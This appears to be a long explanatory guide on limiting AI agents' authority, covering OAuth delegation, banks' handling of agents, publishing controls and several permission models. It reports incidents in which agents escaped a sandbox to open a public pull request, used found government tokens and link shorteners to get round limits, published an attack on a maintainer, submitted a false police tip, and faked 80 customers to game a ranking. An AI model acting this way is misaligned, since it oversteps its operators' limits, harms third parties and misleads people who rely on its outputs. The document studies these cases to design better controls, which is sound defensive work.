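Suppose the uploading agent asks a second agent to check the download link every morning. It could pass on its own token, but then the second agent could also upload files, and the host couldn't tell the two agents apart.

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, is a better way to give the second agent access. The first agent's software sends its token to the server that issues tokens and requests a new one for the second agent. The server can issue a token that only allows reading the page and expires in ten minutes. The standard supports impersonation, where the new token makes the second agent look like the original user, and delegation, which operators need for a useful log because the token names both the user and the agent acting for them.

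Rights should narrow each time an agent passes them on, and Surapani and colleagues make this a condition of a well-formed system. The link checker, for example, doesn't have permission to upload, so it should never be able to give a third agent that permission. NIST mentions work on "transaction tokens", which would carry information about the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents.

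A host may also want proof of who authorised an agent. With signed delegation, the operator issues a statement that identifies the agent and sets out what it may do and when its authority ends. The operator signs the statement cryptographically, so the host can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming identities. It uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and specifies the agent's authority.

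A signed delegation would help a website that currently can't identify who sent an agent. The website could confirm that a real account holder had sent it, and refuse requests that went beyond the delegation. But a signature doesn't clarify a vague instruction such as "may manage the download page", and a hijacked agent can still present a genuine delegation.

A delegation can include a spending limit, but unless the companies share a running total, the agent could spend up to that limit at each one, as with Stripe's cap for each provider. Sending every payment through one broker or one prepaid card is simpler. Rented computers need more care because their cost rises while they run. An email warning at $20 doesn't stop the machine, so the operator needs a limit that shuts it down, and has to accept that this may take the download page offline.

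### Tokens found on government websites

An agent can also use credentials that its operator never gave it. *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (Geo News, 9 October 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed two such cases involving Claude Mythos 5. In both, the model used access tokens from government websites to reach public data that was normally available only for a fee.

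In one case, the model was being tested on working out where a photograph was taken. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the model tried to check its guesses on a government property map but couldn't click on web pages as a person could. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that it found working tokens in a settings file that the map sends to visitors' browsers and used them to query the map's server directly.

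In the other case, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 internally for a statistics task. A state agency's public dashboard gave a token to any visitor. Mythos 5 obtained one and used it to query the database behind the dashboard without paying.

These tokens were hardly secret, and nobody had to break into a server to get them. The agencies had presumably issued them so that their own web pages could display maps and charts. A bearer token can't restrict use to that purpose if the server accepts any request that includes it. The cases therefore show poor access control by the websites as well as overreach by the model. But a person who noticed the fee would probably have realised that the agency expected them to pay it.

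Neither case depended on the operator giving the agent too much access, so narrower OAuth scopes or a shorter expiry on the operator's own tokens would have made no difference. A broker could have helped if all the agent's web traffic had passed through it and it had refused to send any credentials it had not supplied.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its disclosure, which also covered a false tip to the police, as persistence. The models worked around restrictions when they couldn't complete a task as given, and many of the tasks were unclear or impossible. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has heavily restricted some of its internet tools and built software to detect and block such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that the new measures blocked all the disclosed cases in Anthropic's tests. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because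 Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

### NIST's proposed project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) wants to work out how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes building an example system in NCCoE's laboratories from commercially available products and publishing a practical guide to it. Comments were due by 2 April.

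The project would cover how to identify agents, grant them rights, link them to the people they act for, and log their actions. It would also track where the information behind an agent's decisions came from, which matters for prompt injection. The paper considers OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP, SPIFFE and SCIM, as well as Next Generation Access Control, a standard for writing detailed access rules based on the attributes of users and resources.

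Booth and colleagues raise many of the hardest points only as questions. They ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. These are good questions, but in February their paper didn't give operators instructions for resolving them.

NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments, as announced on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). It now releases material and reviews feedback on a rolling basis. *Back to the Future* also draws on the comments and takes clearer positions than the concept paper. According to NIST, enterprises and suppliers of identity systems agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. It recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped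 tokens that work only with the intended service, and says the tools for issuing them already exist.

Two commenters on the post doubted that existing standards are enough. One, from the company Hushmesh, argued that a service dealing with an outside agent also has to trust the organisation that runs the agent, including how it manages its keys. The other objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with the access. Both points seem correct, but they support adding further checks rather than continuing to share passwords.

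The concept paper focuses on agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and many of the systems they use. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. NIST acknowledges that consumer services are harder because a company may not be able to tell an agent from a customer, especially if the customer has given the agent a password.

### Should banks let agents in?

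In late October 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that US banks had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The claim comes from unnamed sources at several banks, according to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. Some of them said that agents had acted beyond their users' instructions, for example by contacting call centres without specific permission.

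The banks have responded by restricting automated access. Engadget names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among them. Some have blocked outside agents, and many are trying to limit them to read-only access, so that an agent can see a balance but can't move money. Mother Jones, citing the Financial Times, adds Citigroup to the list. Bank of America also emailed its customers telling them never to share their username and password with an outside service, including an AI tool, according to Slashdot's *Bank of America Kindly Asks That You Don't Share Your Password* (2026).

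The banks' case is strongest where customers have shared passwords. Most banks require a human to log in, and a senior bank official told Axios that it is hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether an agent has the customer's authorisation or has gone rogue. When a transfer comes from the customer's login, the bank can't tell whether the customer chose the payment or the agent acted on a fraudulent invoice.

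David Sacks, a technology founder and investor, defended customers' use of agents in a statement quoted by The Blaze (2026). He argued that most of the reported activity appeared to involve customers who had shared their credentials so that agents could act for them. This may break a bank's terms, he said, but such cases "are in no way cyberattacks". He wants banks to support agents that customers direct, and cites American Express, which has an authorised connection to Meta's assistant Muse that lets customers grant, limit and revoke access.

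Neither side has published figures showing how much of the activity customers authorised. According to The Blaze, an Axios reporter told CBS News that many agents appeared to have valid customer logins, but that other interactions suggested access without permission. Sacks may therefore be right about most cases but have no answer for any in which agents lacked permission.

Their practical recommendations are closer than the argument suggests. Sacks calls read-only access a sensible interim step and says banks should be careful about full access with a customer's credentials. They still disagree, mainly about what banks should build next. Customers who want an agent to pay their bills will gain little from one that can only tell them a bill is due.

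Banks could offer a payment token with narrow limits, such as up to $150 a month to one electricity company, and require the customer to approve any new recipient. A hijacked agent could then do relatively little damage, and the bank could tell from its log that an agent had made the payment. Customers would still need to know who bears any loss, because some banks' terms already make the customer bear it.

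Read-only access is also risky because a hijacked agent could send a stranger the customer's balance and transaction history. Banks have good reason to limit which records an agent can see and for how long. But if they block agents without offering a usable alternative, some customers will keep sharing their passwords. NIST similarly expects people using consumer services in general to choose the secure method only if it is also the easy one. Muse, for example, connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a financial data-sharing service. Mother Jones explains that customers can either give Plaid their bank login or authorise access through the bank's own site. If a bank closes its own site to agents, those customers can connect only by sharing their password.

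## When may an agent publish something or run a public service?

A token that allows uploads to only one project limits where the research group's agent can publish, but not what it publishes there. The agent could still upload a file containing people's home addresses, or add a sentence to the download page that nobody in the group would have written.

An agent publishes whenever it makes something available to people outside the operator's organisation. Proposing code to someone else's project, submitting a form to a public office, releasing a software package or running a website is much like publishing a blog post, because strangers can act on the agent's work before the operator has looked at it.

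Agents also publish files to get around technical problems. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarises several cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded the file to a public service to get a source its browser could cite. In another, a model uploaded a photograph from its task to use an outside image search. A group of agents working on a spreadsheet couldn't open each other's files because of a configuration fault, so they put the workbook on a public service too. OpenAI says these are individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Still, an operator who had forbidden "publishing" might not have thought of these uploads, since each was only a step in citing, searching or sharing a file.

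### What an operator can take back

Publishing is harder to undo than deleting a file, which an operator can often restore from a backup. How much the operator can take back depends on what the agent published.

| What the agent published | What the operator can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A post or web page | Delete it | Copies, quotations and the opinions readers have formed |
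| A code contribution | Close the proposal | The code and discussion, which people can usually still read |
| A form | Ask the recipient to disregard it | The recipient's record, and anything they have already done about it |
| A software package | Stop new downloads | Every installed copy |
| A running service | Switch it off | Data that visitors sent, unpaid bills and other people's programs that relied on it |

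Fortune (2026) also counts 15 real systems that installed the malicious PyPI package, and removing it from the registry did nothing to those copies.

If the download page claims that the dataset covers every hospital in a region, readers will hold the group responsible for that claim, even if the agent made it up. Leaving the group's name off wouldn't help much, because most readers would still assume that a person wrote the page and had some reason to believe the claim.

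Others may then use the material in their own work. A researcher might base a paper on the dataset, and another agent might copy the claim about hospitals into a report.

### Pull request 287

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Entrants submit results as a pull request, a proposal to add code to a shared project on GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company ran an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, on this benchmark. The unreleased model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step.

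OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. Its sandbox was meant to block outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened pull request 287 on the public project.

OpenAI quickly closed the request, but several entrants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it, ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890. Claude Opus 4.7 made one of these submissions while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the speedrun. According to OpenAI, Opus read the request, used the discoveries in it and credited it.

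Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) confirms that its agents could read current pull requests. Opus reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents struggled to find new ideas on their own and needed "upstream human records" to keep improving. But OpenAI lists a 2,990-step submission among those that cite its model's work, and this is probably the same human entry. If so, both the people and the agents in this contest were building on work that an agent had published against instructions, and Prime Intellect may not have known this when it described the records as human.

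This case did little harm, and other entrants found the contribution useful. But OpenAI could no longer choose whether and when to release an internal result, and a competitor's model benefited within weeks.

The two instructions conflicted, but a careful reader could have worked out which to follow. Under OpenAI's rules, text that a model finds through a tool has no authority. The model could have treated the benchmark's submission rules as part of the task, since OpenAI had asked it to do the benchmark, but the word "only" should have settled the question. The blocked connection was a second sign that GitHub was off limits. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though it doesn't say whether this contributed here.

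Earlier models had faced the same conflict but gave up on the pull request because they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox. So operators should be cautious about assuming that an instruction works just because no agent has broken it yet. OpenAI has since added monitoring that can pause a long session, but the group could avoid this particular conflict more simply by telling its agent to ignore any submission instructions it finds in other people's files.

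### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) writes that Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. According to 404 Media, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided AI agents weren't welcome.

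Shambaugh gives ordinary reasons for the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, partly to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including anyway.

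The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says the agent's main job was to be an "autonomous scientific coder" that would find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The operator had also told the agent to set up a website and blog frequently about its work, because the operator wanted to read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

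The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and, as Shambaugh points out, didn't explain why.

The operator also released the text file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when right. Its only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines appeared or changed.

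Outsiders cannot verify most of this account. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an agent at 5%. He supports the first explanation with a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and research that appeared too quickly for a person to have done it. Against it, the operator is anonymous, and there are no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. These odds are the judgement of the person attacked, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility in some detail.

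Shambaugh thinks the difference matters little to the rest of us, because personal attacks have become easy to produce either way. But it matters for choosing limits, because requiring a person to read each post before release could stop an attack that the agent wrote alone, but not one that the operator wanted.

If the statement is broadly true, the agent had a role but almost no defined scope. "Scientific coder" describes a kind of work, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may write about the people it meets while doing that work. The instruction to blog frequently made this worse, because it put progress reports on a public website when a private log would have given the operator the same information.

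The post also affected how other people saw Shambaugh, in ways the agent's apology could not undo. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute with fabricated quotations from Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations.

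### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including the one with the tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal reports that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

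The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view.

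The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* adds that the department requires a human to review all tips. This is reassuring, but officials didn't explain why the message went to spam, so it's hard to know whether a more detailed false tip would also have gone there. Knowingly giving police a false report is a misdemeanour under Pennsylvania law, although The Indian Express notes that the law refers to "a person".

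Anthropic's prohibitions were all sensible, but the tip arguably broke none of them, since it needed no account and destroyed nothing. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, and an author worried about damage to websites might not think of lies told to the people who run them. If Anthropic had instead listed the forms the model could submit, it would hardly have included one on an unsolved murder page.

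More precise instructions would not always have been enough. Search Engine Journal reports that in a different evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. Many websites don't make clear which click is final. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, also reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and that nobody processed them.

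Anthropic stopped the process that had produced the tip and added a validation step to future tests. It has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a much more reliable limit than a longer list. An operator whose agent does real work on the web can't cut off that access.

### A business with one customer

Software developer Matt Overing gave his agent, SmithersBot, the goal of building its own business. In *How my AI built its own business*, Overing says the agent itself chose the problem to solve, a lack of trust when AI agents pay each other for services. It then built and launched a paid service for other agents.

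The agent chose to measure its success by whether the service reached the top 25 on x402scan, a public ranking of such services. To attract customers, it listed the service in two directories, built a web page for search engines, added files that other agents could read and opened pull requests on GitHub projects that list similar tools. It also changed its target market to automated trading agents. None of this brought in any customers.

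The agent then created and funded about 80 cryptocurrency wallets and bought its own service with each one. This put the service in the top 10 by number of users over the previous 24 hours, although all of those users were the agent.

Overing concludes that people need to be careful about how an agent measures success. That seems right, but he also left the agent free to decide how to promote the business. He says he gave it the goal, but doesn't mention approving a plan or the steps that followed the launch. Even if he had approved a plan to build the service and list it in directories, this would not have covered 80 false customers. The agent turned to them only after the original plan had failed, and by then any earlier approval would have been out of date.

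The evidence is thin, since it comes from a developer's account of his own product, in a post that also advertises it. But the method he describes is plausible and resembles the second GitHub account that an agent created during AISI's tests. In both cases, an agent used extra identities to make its work look more trusted than it was. People who used the ranking to choose a service would have been misled, and honest competitors would have ranked lower.

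### Holding drafts for release

The simplest control is to let the agent write freely but not publish. The agent puts each draft in a private queue, and separate software publishes it after a person approves it. The agent shouldn't have the publishing credential, because that would let it skip the queue.

The person approving the publication needs to see the exact text or file, where it will go and whose name will appear on it. Approval should apply only to that version. If the agent can edit the page afterwards, the group might approve a harmless page and later find a different one in its place. Nobody can read every line of code or a large dataset, so the reviewer also needs a list of changes and the results of automatic checks for things such as passwords and home addresses.

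Holding everything for approval would take too much time, and an operator who tells an agent not to ask would probably approve drafts without reading them. The group could let the agent publish routine changes to the group's own page if they are easy to reverse, such as correcting a file size or restoring the approved version after a failure. The agent should wait for approval before it publishes anything about a named person, sends anything to a public authority or contributes to other people's projects. The same rule should apply to replies as to first posts, since Rathbun's attack followed a rejected proposal.

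### Naming the destinations

An operator should also list the specific places where the agent may publish. An entry for "GitHub" would let the agent write to millions of projects, when the group probably needs only one. For forms, the list should name the page and the purpose, such as reporting a fault to the hosting company. Anything not on the list requires a new request.

Pull request 287 shows why this list can't exist only in the instructions. OpenAI had named one destination and blocked the others, and the model still found a gap. The group should enforce the list through both the agent's credentials and its network access, so that a mistake in one doesn't let the agent reach unlisted destinations. If the agent tries to reach one, the group should stop it and review what it was doing, even if the attempt failed.

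Reading is hard to separate from publishing on the web. A browser often sends a search the same way it sends a false police tip, so software that blocks all form submissions will also break many searches. Even opening a link can send information out, because a web address can contain text. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit on web addresses that Anthropic had set partly to prevent injection attacks. Anyone who has such a short link can usually open it, so the agent has in effect published the longer address. An agent that handles private data is safer with a short list of sites it may contact than with a general ban on "posting".

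### Running it privately first

Before the download page goes public, the agent can build it at an address that only the group can open. The group can then check the files, the contact details and the licence, and see what the page does when someone requests a missing file. The agent can also upload a software package to a private registry first, or submit a form to a practice copy first.

The private version must give the agent no way to reach the public one. Anthropic's research model submitted a real form after it lost its practice copy, so a test setup should stop working entirely when the copy is unavailable. Moving from private to public should also be a separate step that the agent can't take alone. Otherwise, an agent told to "test it, then launch it" could launch without further approval.

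A private test won't show how strangers will use the page. Overing's service could have passed every technical test and still had no customers, and the false purchases began only after launch. The group should therefore approve the launch and the promotion separately, and require new approval if the agent changes its method.

### Caps and an end date

A traffic cap limits the bill if the page becomes popular, and it limits how many people receive a bad file. The group could allow 20 downloads on the first day and raise the cap once someone has heard from a few users. The host should enforce the cap, because an agent whose goal is to keep the page available has a reason to raise the cap.

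Spending caps can miss some kinds of abuse. When SmithersBot bought its own service, most of the money presumably moved between its own wallets, so Overing may have lost little apart from fees. A cap on total losses would probably not have caught the scheme, but a limit on the number of payments or new wallets would have caught it much earlier.

Agents also use other people's time. A volunteer may need an hour to review a code proposal that an agent produced in minutes. A reasonable limit would be one open proposal per project until a maintainer replies, and none where the project doesn't accept work from agents.

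Every public page or service should have an end date that the host or a separate program enforces. For a temporary download page, this can be the day the files disappear. Suddenly removing a package that other people's programs depend on could cause more trouble than leaving it up, so its date should instead be a deadline for someone to decide whether to maintain it, hand it over or announce its closure. The group should put the date on the page from the start so that users can plan for it.

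### Someone who can take it down

Each publication needs a named person who can remove it without the agent's help. That person needs their own login to the host and the authority to act without consulting others first. The page should give a contact address that the person reads, because a complaint about the agent is of little use if only the agent sees it. Shambaugh had no such contact. Days after the attack, nobody had come forward as the agent's operator, and it was still active on GitHub.

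Whoever takes the page down should first stop the agent and its scheduled programs, then revoke its publishing credential, and only then remove the page. The research group told its agent to keep the page running, so if the page is deleted first, the agent may notice and put it back. Before removing the page, the person should save a copy with the date and address, since the group may need to correct what people read. Shambaugh similarly asked GitHub not to delete Rathbun's account, so that a public record would remain.

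Once the agent has sent a form, the named person can only contact the recipient and explain, so they need a record of every form the agent sent, including the exact text. Anthropic found the murder tip when it reviewed old transcripts, more than two months after the model had sent it. The group should also give a second person the same access, because the named person will sometimes be on holiday.

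## Which permission models could limit an agent with a broad goal?

A permission model is a method for deciding whether the surrounding software should carry out each action an agent requests. It limits which mistakes the agent can make, whereas someone who can take a page down can shorten how long a mistake lasts.

The principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access it needs, is hardly controversial. An international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 listed it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. An operator with a broad goal can't list the agent's needs in advance, so the proposed models differ mainly in who works them out and when.

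### Fixed roles and permissions for each task

Most companies give people access by role. For example, an administrator decides what engineers may use, and every engineer gets the same permissions. Rewriting each employee's permissions for each task would take too much time. But an agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can read each one and work out a shorter list of permissions for it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much it helps to limit an agent's permissions to those its task needs. The dataset describes a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing people outside the company. It contains 600 tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs. Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points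 of exposure.

The system starts with the department's role. A small language model, RoBERTa-large, then uses the task description to estimate how likely the task is to need each permission. In the recommended setting, the system grants the riskiest permissions only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8. The threshold for the others is 0.6 or 0.4. Fixed rules then remove dangerous pairs of permissions, such as database access together with web requests, except in departments whose work needs both.

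Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100. Roles alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%. That left the agent with just under five points of exposure per task, about half a point of which came from permissions the task didn't need.

However, the 84.4% also includes permissions that the system withheld even though the tasks needed them, which happened in 23 of the 100 tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary (its precision). No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at the same setting.

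These results come from a synthetic dataset in which no task description was malicious. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can change the description could make the model grant too much. A broad goal is also harder to classify than a specific task. For example, "Keep a public download page for this dataset running for 30 days" doesn't indicate whether the agent will need to change a web address in week three. Depending on how strict it is, a classifier would either refuse this permission or leave it available for the whole month.

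### Rules checked at each tool call

Noyan's rules against dangerous pairs of permissions had no effect while the language model was working, because the model never granted a forbidden pair. With the model switched off, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 tasks blocked, 56 would have used only one permission in the pair, so the rules should have been based on the permissions an agent was using rather than those it held.

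Several systems therefore check each tool call as the agent makes it, much as a broker does. A rule for the download page might allow "upload" if the project is "survey", the file is smaller than two gigabytes and the date is before day 31. The rule covers the details of the call as well as the name of the tool, so the agent can upload to one project and not to another.

Progent applies programmable rules to tool calls. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to expand them. This is sensible, since an unnecessary permission can do much more harm than the delay an unnecessary restriction usually causes. MiniScope works out a hierarchy of permissions and limits the agent to those its task requires. Conseca, according to Noyan, generates a policy each time the agent attempts an action and checks the action against it.

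Generating rules during the task helps with needs that nobody foresaw, but the agent's recent activity, such as reading a malicious web page, could then affect the rules. Noyan prefers to set permissions before the agent starts, when a compromised agent can't yet influence them, and to check only for dangerous combinations during the task. This seems a good split, although Noyan hasn't tested the checks during the task.

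### Authority that only shrinks

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines a relation between two sets of limits that can express the rule that an agent can't pass on rights it lacks:

{q : q ⊨ A} ⊆ {q : q ⊨ B}

For delegation, the symbols have the following meanings:

- B is the authority of the delegator, the agent or person passing on the work.
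- A is the authority of the delegate, the agent receiving it.
- q is a request, such as "upload this file to the survey project on day 9".
- ⊨ means "satisfies", so q ⊨ A means that the request is within every limit in A.
- {q : q ⊨ A} is the set of all requests that satisfy A, or everything the delegate may do.
- ⊆ means "is a subset of", so every request in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

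The delegate may do only what the delegator may do. Sometimes each of two sets of permissions allows something the other forbids, so an agent with one set can't grant the other. For example, an agent that may upload three gigabytes on weekdays can't authorise another to upload one gigabyte on any day, because the second agent could then upload on Sundays.

The rule applies to each request separately, so it doesn't protect a shared budget. An agent with $20 could give two delegates $20 each, and together they could spend $40. The operator needs one running total, as with Stripe's separate caps for each provider.

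An agent can also receive rights from two delegators. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation between agents can branch and merge. If one person lets an agent read a private dataset and another lets it post to a public website, the agent can do something neither person could do alone. Checking each delegation separately wouldn't reveal this.

A delegator's authority may change after it has passed some of it to an agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that ordinary access tokens handle this badly because their contents stay the same after they are issued. The paper proposes storing each delegation as a relationship with conditions, such as "only inside the company network", and checking the agent's identity and inherited authority at every request. An operator can add these checks without rewriting its existing access rules. The paper also provides proofs and measures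 how much the checks slow a system down. These results are useful, but they don't show how often the checks would prevent harm.

An agent's permissions can also change between the approval of an action and its execution. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. If the software checked the order only when it joined the queue, the order would still go through. Shajari therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects orders with an old number at the moment of execution. This worked in scripted tests with a simulated broker. For the download page, it would mean checking an upload when the host is about to publish it, even if the agent requested it an hour earlier.

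### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent get extra access quickly but charging it for every minute it holds that access. The operator sets a baseline, which is the small amount of access the agent always has, and an envelope, which is the most it can get without a change of policy. The organisation sets a ceiling that rules out dangerous combinations, however much the agent can pay.

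The agent pays from a budget of points that refills slowly. Its cost per minute is:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one piece of extra access. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Each h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has recently made many requests. The multiplier s increases as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination.

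The main forbidden combination is access to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with one of these has an s of 1.5, and an agent with two has an s of 3. The software blocks the third. Giving up access doesn't lower s during the same session, because whatever the agent has read is still in its context.

In the worked example, a coding agent that reads public comments has to repair a program. Reading the code uses 1.5 points a minute (1.5 × 1). Reading and changing it uses 12 (3 × (1 + 3)), because the agent can then change something in public. An agent that reads for six minutes, then gets permission to write for six more and gives up both permissions when it finishes, uses 93 points. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

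Access also expires automatically. With the suggested settings, permission to read lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to write up to 20. If the budget runs out, the software withdraws all the extra access at once.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a malicious comment contains instructions for the agent to collect and publish private code. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling prevents it from publishing anything. The budget only limits how much the agent can read and for how long, which is weaker protection because leaking a file takes seconds.

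These numbers are illustrative, so the simulation isn't evidence that the model works. Like a broker, the system fails if the agent can reach the same resources another way.

The ceiling could also block legitimate work. If the research group's agent reads messages from visitors and has access to unpublished data, it can't publish in the same session. Someone would have to approve an exception, or a trusted process would have to prepare a clean file for a separate session.

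### Least autonomy

Parisel is more concerned with what several agents could do together. Least autonomy starts with a map of the organisation, in which each file or system belongs to a team, each team to a department, and so on. It then measures how far apart two actions are on that map:

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F is between 1 and 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are. In Parisel's example, the finance and engineering departments are in the same division, which is at depth 1. With F at 1.75, an action in one department is about 0.22 from an action in the other, while two resources that share only the organisation as a whole are 0.875 apart.

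The model also maps which agents can influence each other, either because one can write something the other reads or because they can send each other messages. It keeps only links where the agents' actions are far enough apart to matter. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent can take two actions that are too far apart, either itself or through agents it can influence.
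- The organisation has explicitly allowed every remaining link between agents.
- No group of agents can combine its permissions in certain prohibited ways.

One prohibited combination involves an agent that requests access and another that approves it. If the first can write the evidence that the second reads, it may be able to obtain its own approval. The research group could accidentally create this problem by asking one agent to write pages and another to approve them based on the first agent's summary. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal the problem.

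Parisel treats any possible influence as a risk, even if no harmful instruction passes between the agents. This will produce false alarms, especially where many agents can message each other. The measure also assigns zero distance to two actions on the same resource, so it doesn't distinguish between reading a project and deleting it. Least autonomy therefore supplements ordinary permissions, as Parisel intends. The only demonstration so far uses a made-up company.

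### Comparing the models

| Model | Who or what decides on access, and when | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | An administrator, before any task | Simple and familiar | Gives every task the access that any task in the role might need |
| Permissions for each task | A classifier, when the task arrives | Removes most unnecessary access | Often withholds something the task needs |
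| Rules at each call | Software, when the agent acts | Can check the exact file, recipient or amount | Someone or something has to write good rules |
| Shrinking authority | The delegator, when it passes on work | Stops delegates from gaining rights | Doesn't limit totals across several delegates |
| Elastic least privilege | The agent, within limits the operator and organisation set | Handles needs that change during the task | Depends on sensible prices and complete control of access |
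| Least autonomy | A security team, when it designs or changes the system | Finds risky combinations across agents | Doesn't judge individual actions and may raise many false alarms |

These models can mostly be used together. For a small job like the download page, rules checked at each call and shrinking authority are probably enough. The prices in the elastic model would take effort to set up for one agent that needs little extra access. Least autonomy becomes more useful when an organisation has so many agents that nobody knows which ones read each other's work.

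### A complete grant for the download page

The research group could write down its agent's authority as follows. Software outside the agent would enforce each part.

| Part of the grant | Terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep a public download page for the survey dataset running for 30 days |
| Destinations | The survey project at the hosting company, the public page itself, and one internal address for reports |
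| Actions | Read the project's files; upload or restore a version the group has approved; correct the file size and date shown on the page; send reports |
| Budget | $20 in total and no more than 10 uploads a day |
| Expiry | Noon on day 31 |
| Delegation | One other agent may open the public page and check the link, for up to 10 minutes at a time. It may not delegate further |
| Anything else | Refuse, and report the request to the named person |

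The group still has to decide how the software will recognise an approved version. For each approved file, the software could store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the agent changes the file, the new fingerprint won't match the stored one, and the software blocks the upload.

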